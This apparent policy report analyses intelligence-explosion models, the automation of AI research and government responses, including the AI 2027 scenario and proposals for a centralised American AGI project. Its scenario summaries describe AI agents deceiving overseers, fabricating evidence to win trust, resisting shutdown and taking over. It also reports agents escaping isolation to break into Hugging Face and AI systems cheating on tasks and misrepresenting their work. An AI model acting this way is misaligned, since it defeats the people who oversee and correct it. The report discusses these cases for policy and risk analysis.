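The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

growth rate ∝ S^(αλ−β)

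Better software supplies more research effort, with a strength of αλ, but it also leaves harder problems, with a strength of β. The returns r are the ratio αλ/β. If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth gets faster as software improves. Growth slows if r is less than 1 and continues at a constant rate if r equals 1.

Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(β−αλ) times as long as the one before. At the median values this is 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last. If αλ stays at 0.3, each doubling takes 14 percent less time when r is 3.6 and 37 percent more when r is 0.4. Davidson and Houlden also lower r by a fixed amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limits of efficiency, so every explosion in their model eventually slows down.

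### How they estimated r

The estimate starts from one measurement and then goes through five adjustments.

| Step | Value of r after it |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data on image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
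| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled 1.4 times, so the measured value of r is 1.4. Davidson and Houlden base some of their adjustments to this figure on data. They double r to account for capability because small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. To account for hardware staying fixed, they compare two estimates of how long training efficiency takes to double, nine months and 16 months, and reduce r in that proportion. The other adjustments rest mostly on judgement. Together, the adjustments nearly triple r and then bring it down to slightly below 1.4.

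Davidson and Houlden then allow for an error of a factor of three in either direction and treat equal proportional steps within the range as equally likely. This gives about a 58 percent chance that the value is above 1, which they report as "probably (~60%)" for accelerating progress. If they had centred the range on 0.8 instead of 1.2, the chance would have been about 40 percent. The difference between 0.8 and 1.2 is small compared with the uncertainty in any of the adjustments.

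Some newer evidence supports them. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates from historical data, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, again with a lot of uncertainty. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else held it back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Tom Davidson is one of the paper's 22 authors, so the paper is not an independent check on his model.

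### A worked example

Ten doublings multiply effective compute by 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude. At the recent pace of about 3.6 months per doubling, that takes three years. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes two months. The time needed for all ten then depends on whether the later doublings are faster or slower.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings take | The tenth takes | A response that takes 24 months |
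|---|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 9 months | 8 days | comes 15 months late |
| Equal | 20 months | 2 months | comes 4 months late |
| 20% longer | 52 months | 10 months | comes 28 months before the end |

The unprepared government, which takes 24 months to respond, is too late in two of the three cases, including the one without any acceleration. Even in the slowest case, AI has gone through nearly seven of the ten doublings by the time the government's measure takes effect. A prepared government that needs only six months would act after about four doublings in the fastest case.

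It would also be hard to tell early on which case applied. The first two doublings take 3.6 months together if they are getting shorter, 4 months if they are equal and 4.4 months if they are getting longer. Nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to be confident about a difference of a few weeks, and the three cases would become clearly distinguishable only when the fastest was nearly over.

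These rates of change are well within Davidson and Houlden's range, but comparing them requires a conversion because their unit of software is smaller than a doubling of effective compute. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months by their measure and provided half of all progress, so three years of overall progress equals 24 of their doublings. With αλ at its median, the 20 percent shortening then corresponds to an r of about 1.8 and the 20 percent lengthening to an r of about 0.7.

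### What the simulations gave

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, each time drawing random values from their ranges. These are the shares of runs in which progress was at least this fast, rounded as they recommend:

| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least ten years | about 20% | about 10% |

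About three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3. The simulation starts with AI that can already replace the company's researchers, so Davidson and Houlden expect it to end with AI that is far better than people in many fields. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require either a new kind of AI or about 30 orders of magnitude of room for improvement. They also see a roughly 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario.

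Much of the three-year result comes from the initial speed-up and doesn't need an explosion. At eight times the old pace, software doubles every 11 days, and the 24 doublings take nine months even if the pace never increases further. If r stayed at 1.2 throughout, the feedback would shorten this to about six months. So the first year could still be fast even if r is below 1. But for ten years of progress in one year, software would have to improve at an average of 20 times its old pace. According to Davidson and Houlden, that requires both high returns and limits that are far away.

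They also tested a version in which AI gradually takes over research during the five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, at 59 percent, but the chance of ten years of progress rose to 32 percent. They think the increase came from using more generous values for r and for the limits, because this version starts earlier, when more improvements are left to find.

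### Objections to the model

Researchers need computing power to test ideas by experiment, and in Davidson and Houlden's model the supply doesn't grow. Their equation assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of computing power. Economists who doubt this use a different formula, with a number ρ (rho) that falls below zero when one input is a poor replacement for the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast. If thinking and computing carry equal weight, the limit is 2^(1/0.2), or 32 times, compared with 2 times if ρ is −1.

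Making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve at an average of six times its old pace, which is well within a ceiling of 30 but impossible under a ceiling of 2. Any ceiling would eventually end the acceleration, because research effort would stop growing while improvements kept getting harder to find.

Chan and colleagues report that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. There is little data on whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a huge model, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones, and better methods might let them extrapolate further. Davidson and Houlden add that the largest training runs have grown along with the supply of computers, so the number of experiments near that size hasn't increased in recent years, yet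 software has still improved.

For this reason, Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter when computing power stops growing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight in producing research, which cuts r to a third of its value and puts it below 1. If Davidson and Houlden had made that larger cut at the same point in their chain of adjustments, they would have ended at about 0.5 instead of 1.2. The post suggests testing the question directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. AI companies could do this now, and it would be more useful than further argument about the formula.

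Another objection is that some research tasks may resist automation. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast at most. Jones (2025) argues more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, that the gain depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks slow research. Davidson and Houlden avoid the problem by measuring only from the point when AI can do every task, so tasks that are hard to automate would delay the explosion but not slow it once it began. Chan and colleagues cite another model, also partly Davidson's, in which automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it spreads fast enough, but that model includes advances in hardware as well as software. They acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult.

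The equation already includes diminishing returns, so the dispute is over how soon they set in. Most fields of research show steeper diminishing returns than AI software has so far. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of software progress. In Davidson and Houlden's own model, r declines steadily as software approaches its limits, but they concede that it might fall much earlier or stay high until the end. If r fell early, the large initial speed-up would still happen, but progress would soon slow again.

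Training is also too slow for a doubling every few days, since a large run can take three months or more. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth can become infinite within a finite time only if the time between AI generations shrinks towards zero. Davidson and Houlden don't need infinite growth, but they do need training to get shorter. They tested a version in which developers use some of each improvement to speed up training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. This changed the results by no more than two percentage points. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests such speedups are possible because better algorithms have repeatedly made experiments and training runs more efficient. Chan and colleagues are less sure how far this can go.

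The hardest objection to answer is that Davidson and Houlden guessed most of the ranges. They acknowledge this and single out the distance to the limits as especially uncertain. Their measure of software also converts greater intelligence into an equivalent number of extra copies, but one far more intelligent researcher might do in a month what no number of ordinary researchers could. Because these errors could make the estimates too high or too low, they are a reason to distrust the 60 percent figure but not to replace it with one near zero.

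### How much AI research AI did in 2026

AI companies now publish some figures on how far their research is automated. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings for this measure.

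AI's share of research work rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 35 percent faster than without AI. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74 percent, or smaller, because people spend time checking and correcting what it does. Chan and colleagues still describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. AI's share could keep growing for some time before the pace clearly changed, and then each further increase would matter more. Going from 50 to 75 percent would double the maximum speed, and so would going from 75 to 87.5 percent.

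METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability rather than use. Its time horizon metric is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the horizon at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5, and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May the best systems had exceeded the range the test could measure reliably, and METR warned that its existing tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

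A system with a 16-hour horizon fails half of all tasks that long, so someone has to check its work to find the failures. A good test score also doesn't guarantee that the system speeds up real work. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI carries out months-long research projects by mid-2028, but these extend a trend well beyond the range anyone can currently measure.

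### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

The speed at which AI could improve itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, and the share of work that AI does is only part of that feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses each step of the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another, and multiplies the elasticities together.

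Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a 1 percent improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5 percent, and that 1 percent more research output makes the next AI 0.8 percent better. The product of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.4, so an initial 1 percent improvement leads to another 0.4 percent, then 0.16 percent, and so on, for a total of about 1.7 percent. AI helps to improve itself, but the gains shrink each round, so there is no explosion. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

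From a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though the loops seem to be getting stronger. This is consistent with Davidson and Houlden, who describe what would happen after full automation. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached that threshold, but they think the newest systems are probably approaching it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how the loops will change as AI takes over the remaining work.

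Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between AI that gets better at AI research and AI that gets better at economically valuable work more broadly. A company might automate progress on its own benchmarks extremely well and still have a system mediocre at running a factory or planning a military campaign. Governments would then have more time than the speed of research suggested, but less if skill at AI research carried over easily to everything else.

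A government can't wait until progress is visibly accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number used for epidemics, which is the average number of new cases each case leads to. The version for AI compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, small improvements build on each other from one generation to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices a faster pace, and progress can also be fast while it is below 1, for instance if companies are buying more computers. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, the first doubling takes 11 days and the second only about nine hours less, a difference too small for an official to notice from the pace alone.

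### Three risks and three priorities

Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades, but they see three main dangers. One is that AI's abilities could grow faster than society can adapt. In computer security, attackers and defenders might both work at the speed of AI. The contest is less even in biology, because AI can help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

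Another danger is losing control of the AI. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could sabotage the training of its successor. Chan and colleagues point to an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The remaining danger is that an explosion could turn a modest lead over other companies or states into a decisive one, and that rivals who see this coming could attack first.

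They are cautious about how much of this will happen. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, which would give people more time. Even a generally superhuman AI would have to wait for physical experiments, supplies of unusual materials and regulators. It might also speed up safety research, and rivals might get the same abilities soon enough to preserve the balance of power. These doubts concern the consequences of an intelligence explosion and would hold even if Davidson and Houlden were right about its speed.

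The paper first recommends that governments find out what is happening inside AI companies. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, proposes auditors who work inside the companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and how companies divide their research spending. Researchers need the spending breakdown to estimate r properly. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI inside companies or don't specify what to measure. Better information would help governments notice a change sooner, but it wouldn't help them decide or act faster.

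The second priority is to develop ways to steer or slow an explosion. GovAI's examples include safety requirements for further development, isolated computers for automated research, the ability to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements with tools for verifying compliance. The third is to prepare society for the effects through emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics and mass unemployment, and through AI that obeys the law. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance and act as evidence comes in.

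One of the proposals, a speed limit on the growth of AI's abilities, would change the timing in the worked example. If a rule kept effective compute doubling every 3.6 months, its recent pace, the ten doublings would take three years, and a government with a 24-month response time would finish responding a year before the last doubling ended. Someone would have to be able to measure the doublings reliably and have the authority to enforce the limit before the first one began. Whoever held that authority could also misuse it. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the paper, mentions the paper's warning that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

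## Two scenarios of government response

Two accounts of a future with advanced AI, both published in April 2025, give governments very different roles because they differ on how quickly change will come. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which AI far surpasses people within a year and officials never quite catch up. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, which would give ordinary institutions time to adjust.

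*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story, written by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors including the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but gives readers something definite to dispute. When the scenario came out, the team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

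### What officials learn, and when

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its systems, from Agent-0 to Agent-5, to help build the next. The middle column shows how many times faster OpenBrain's algorithmic research goes with AI than without it.

| Date | Research speed | What governments know and do |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.5 to 2 | China begins merging its companies' AI research and builds a protected zone for data centres beside a nuclear power station |
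| January 2027 | 3 | A few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do |
| February 2027 | 3 to 4 | OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council and the Defense Department; China steals Agent-2's weights |
| May 2027 | 4 to 10 | The President has seen an early version of Agent-3; OpenBrain's staff must get security clearances within two months |
| August 2027 | 25 | The White House plans for emergencies, including attacks on Chinese data centres |
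| October 2027 | 50 or more | A leak reaches the press, and a new committee votes on whether to stop using Agent-4 |

OpenBrain tells the government about Agent-2 because the executive branch is almost the only institution that could stop the company. A staff memo in February sets out the President's options, up to full nationalisation. His advisers from the technology industry warn him against nationalisation, so he only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. These come too late to stop Chinese intelligence from copying the model's weights in under two hours. The President orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little damage because 40 percent of China's AI computing power is already inside a protected zone.

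Few other people know what the newest systems can do. OpenBrain has promised to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the institute learns nothing about systems the company keeps internal. The American public first gets a weaker version of Agent-3 in July. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any person and secretly works against the company's instructions.

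The company's safety researchers find signs of this and write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House and OpenBrain amend their existing contract, without a new law from Congress, to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees.

Some researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

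### Which steps depend on speed

In *AI 2027*, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent in December. Officials react quickly, with only eight months between the first briefing and the committee, but they still have very little time left. If they choose wrongly, December is probably the last month in which people could keep control.

In August OpenBrain's algorithmic research is going 25 times as fast as it would without AI, so DeepCent's two-month lag is worth about four years of algorithmic progress at the old rate. This is the main argument against a pause. Two months would hardly matter at an ordinary pace, so the argument would be much weaker in a slow takeoff.

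The evidence is also poor because there is so little time to collect it. By September OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so even a month of extra tests looks like a very long delay. In a slower takeoff, the safety team could run those tests before anyone had to vote, and Congress could pass a law in response to public anger. OpenBrain's American competitors ask for regulation in July, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support.

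Other parts of the story could happen at any takeoff speed. Well before research accelerates, OpenBrain's security is too weak to stop Chinese spies. China starts to centralise in mid-2026. The British would know just as little in a slow takeoff if OpenBrain kept its best systems to itself, although they would have longer to find out.

AI 2027 describes its pace as very uncertain and says the progress it assigns to 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. If it went five times slower, it would take five years, and a government that needed eight months to set up a committee would have years to correct the committee's mistakes.

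### Two votes apart

The story has two endings, depending on the committee's vote. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the outcome.

If the committee continues, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee trust it and produces that evidence. China offers large concessions for a pause, and most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President that he shouldn't stop when he is winning. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces both of them with a joint successor, which has none of the goals people intended. The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

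In the *AI 2027* ending where the committee slows down, OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside experts, who question isolated copies until their lies contradict each other. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable system whose written reasoning people can follow.

Building a weaker system shrinks OpenBrain's lead over China. To protect the remaining lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He effectively closes the AGI projects of the five strongest American competitors and has them sell most of their computers to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The competitors' leaders don't sue, because they get places in the new organisation.

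The result is a centralised project under a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because they don't trust each other or the AI. All members can read one another's exchanges with the AI, and because its reasoning is readable, it is hard for anyone to train a secret loyalty into it.

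The committee also decides how much help AI may give each candidate in the 2028 presidential election. It treats both parties alike, partly out of principle and partly because members fear a whistleblower. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, most voters accept this, and he wins the election. The United States later dominates a world government. Most people live comfortably, and a very small group controls the AIs.

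Kokotajlo and his co-authors prefer slowing down to racing, but don't recommend either course. Even in the better ending, everyone depends on the restraint of a committee of at most twenty people, who directly control the technology and can change the AI's intended goals. The Interim Committee of 1945 was also small, but it could only advise a president.

### Why adoption might take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call all three "normal" technologies, and expect AI to spread through the economy as the other two did, with people and institutions in control of how they use it. They don't mean that these technologies are unimportant.

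They separate three processes that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application, which they call innovation, turns those methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Adoption, or diffusion, is the spread of those products. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, Narayanan divides adoption into early use and adaptation. At first, individuals might use AI to make simple apps for themselves. Later, people might expect software tailored to each of them.

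Faster invention doesn't speed up the other processes by the same amount. A model may be capable of a task without doing it reliably enough for a product. An AI that reads 95 percent of medical scans correctly might do very well on a test, but a hospital would still need someone to catch the 5 percent it misreads. Exams are also a poor guide to professional work. An AI can pass a law exam without being able to handle a client's case, because the exam leaves out much of what lawyers do.

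Even a good product spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and airlines have to satisfy regulators and answer for accidents. Organisations also have to change before they gain much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electric power, which did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after the first central power station opened. Owners had replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the old layout. The large gains came after they redesigned their factories around production lines.

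If AI follows this pattern, governments don't need an emergency committee. A medical regulator can deal with AI in hospitals and a transport regulator with self-driving cars, each learning from its mistakes. A government that takes 24 months to respond could do so ten times over twenty years.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for catastrophes mainly by building resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, better defences against cyberattacks and more technical expertise in government. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few approved developers.

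They argue that such limits would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build AI spreads and the cost of matching a given system falls. Restriction would also create the concentration of power that many of its supporters fear. If only a few organisations had the technology, an error or abuse at one of them could affect everyone who depended on it, and fewer outsiders would be able to find flaws or build defences. Both endings of *AI 2027* carry this risk, because nearly everything in them depends on one company and its committee.

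Their remaining worry, as oliviahelens summarises it in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal. They therefore want governments to make reducing this uncertainty a goal in itself.

Resilience relies on surviving the first failures and learning from them. That works for most cyberattacks, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone learned much. Defenders also have to adopt the new defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that adoption is slow. A water company might take years to install AI that finds weaknesses in its computers, while a criminal could use similar AI the day it came out. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage defenders to use AI, but that policy works only if some adoption is much faster than they generally expect.

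### How AI 2027 has held up

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project checked the first year of its scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that quantitative progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, developments that the scenario fits into 12 months would take about 18. The result depends on the averaging method. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the paper averages by category instead.

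The errors went in both directions. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The estimated speed-up of research from AI was also well below the prediction, mainly because the authors decided their starting estimate had been too high.

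By July 2026 they thought the overall figure was "more like 75%". In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of roughly 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. The authors are grading themselves and chose which numbers to include, so an independent grader might get a different result. A slower pace would give governments only a few extra months. At 75 percent of the speed, the takeoff from March to December 2027 would last 12 months instead of nine, and at 65 percent it would last 14.

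The update also contains a simple forecast of when AI will automate coding. It starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 for August 2026, which is 1 above the pace without AI. He expects this excess to double every five months and thinks full automation corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in the spring of 2028.

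He defines full automation as the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for code. Extending the scenario at 75 percent of its pace puts full automation in mid-2027, while 60 percent puts it in early 2028. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because his methods gave similar answers, though the authors admit they may have unconsciously chosen values that supported their existing views. Their colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 60 percent chance by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035.

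They also disagree about takeoff speed. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. The August model gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability because it now includes the time needed to retrain systems with better methods. All the August forecasts assume that only technology limits the pace. They estimate how much time a government would have if it did nothing to slow AI down, but they don't predict what it would do.

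The scenario's political predictions have done worse than its technical ones. It has China start merging its AI projects in mid-2026, but as far as its authors can tell, this has not happened. Their biggest error was in predicting how important the public would think AI was. They also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but in February they put the lead at zero to two months. If several companies are nearly equal, a government could not slow AI much by controlling one of them. The predictions about American politics are still largely untested, because the briefing, the theft and the committee are all set in 2027.

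### What the adoption figures show

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. About 18 percent said they did in November 2025 and about 22 percent in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031.

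Even if half of all firms used AI, that would not mean the economy had been transformed. The survey counts a shop that writes advertisements with a chatbot the same as a company that has reorganised itself around AI. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, it measures the spread of early use and misses most of the adaptation that follows. But it also misses large increases in use at firms that had already adopted AI.

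Employment figures so far mostly fit a slow transition. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds AI's effects too mixed to support talk of an imminent "AI jobs apocalypse", though it sees some evidence that AI has reduced demand for young office workers. Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, but AI may be only part of the reason.

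*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by contrast, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, although it forecasts that this growth will slow. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's graders noted that since the grading, revenue had exceeded the scenario's predictions by even more. Customers are therefore buying much more AI even though the share of firms using it is rising slowly. Heavy use by a minority of firms, such as software companies, would explain both.

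Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion guide to their essay in September 2025. Later that year, the two teams wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it reaches strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Their remaining disagreement is narrower. It is mainly over whether strong AGI could arrive within a few years, and slow adoption by ordinary firms is little evidence either way.

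### Which speed matters for which danger

An AI company can use a new model for its own research almost immediately, because it already has the data and computers and doesn't need anyone's permission. A hospital that wants to use the same model may have to run a trial, sign a contract, retrain staff and find out who is liable for mistakes. AI capability can therefore rise quickly inside a few companies while most of the economy changes slowly.

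Mass unemployment and unfair automated decisions depend mostly on adoption. An AI that could do every accountant's job would put few accountants out of work until employers had bought it and reorganised around it. Governments would have some time to see the effects and change taxes, benefits or labour law.

A cyberattack, an engineered virus or a theft of model weights requires very little adoption of AI, since one capable user may be enough. The same is true of an AI that sabotages research inside the company that built it. A small group trying to use AI to seize power would need the cooperation of the institutions it wanted to control, but would not have to wait for most businesses to adopt AI. For these dangers, the time a government has to respond depends mainly on how fast the best systems improve and who can use them.

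The takeover in the race ending of *AI 2027* requires rapid deployment as well as superintelligence. Agent-5 is superintelligent at the end of 2027, but it avoids an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. It first wins the trust of officials, enters the armed forces and directs the building of factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If armies and factories adopted AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the takeover would take much longer, and people would have more chances to notice. Winning over officials would be easier, because the President and his senior advisers could start relying on an AI in a week, without waiting for any department to reorganise.

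Ordinary adoption statistics are therefore a poor warning of the dangers that could arrive first. Between March and August 2026, AI's share of Anthropic's research grew by 25 percentage points by the company's own measure. At the average rate in the Census figures, the share of American firms using AI would have grown by two or three points over the same five months.

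## Proposals for a single American AGI project

The earliest dangers from AI could come from the most capable systems, and a few American companies build most of those. The United States government could respond by taking over their development. Supporters hope that such a centralised project would keep model weights away from China and win the race to build AGI, while some opponents fear that it would provoke that race.

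### What the proposals would merge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading companies to merge their work "voluntarily", and his quotation marks suggest they would have little choice. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power. The companies could stay privately owned and form a joint venture with the big cloud providers under defence contracts, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin build aircraft for the Pentagon. Military uses would stay with the government, and companies could develop civilian products once the initial danger had passed. Boeing similarly used what it had learned from building bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

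He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also argues for it. He thinks no private company can protect its models from Chinese intelligence, and no chief executive should command what could become the world's most powerful weapon. Regulation might be enough if AI advanced slowly, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week, so he would put the decision-makers inside the project. That works only if the government starts early. He wants a couple of years before an intelligence explosion to secure the sites and prepare officials, because a government that stepped in during one might find spies had already stolen everything.

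He says less about who would be in charge. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the senior officials, so that Congress is not shut out as it was from the atomic bomb project. He does not otherwise specify the chain of command, and complains that hardly anyone has worked on it.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the same comparison in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The proposed measures are much more modest than the name. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement,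 which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

Under the recommendation, private developers would stay separate and receive government money, so this would not be a centralised project in the sense used here. The recommendation also does not name anyone to run the programme or set any safety conditions. Congress may not act on it. *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, a summary of the report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that the commission's advice often leads to no action.

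*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed design, though it takes no position on whether the government should build such a project. Under this design, the government would take direct control of AGI development. It might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept its contracts, and to control the supply of AI computers so that nobody outside the project could train a leading model. The companies would still exist but could no longer compete at the frontier. It is unclear whether the act allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

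Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts that could forbid the project to train a larger model or use it internally. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the appointments on an existing safety board for nuclear weapons plants. The President nominates that board's five members and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but the AGI board's decisions would be binding. Developers would need a supermajority of the board to agree that a model was safe before they trained it, refined it, used it for research or gave it access to more systems. Any technical employee could stop a training run at once, and the President could also order a halt. Extending a halt called by an employee would require approval from more and more senior people as the hours passed.

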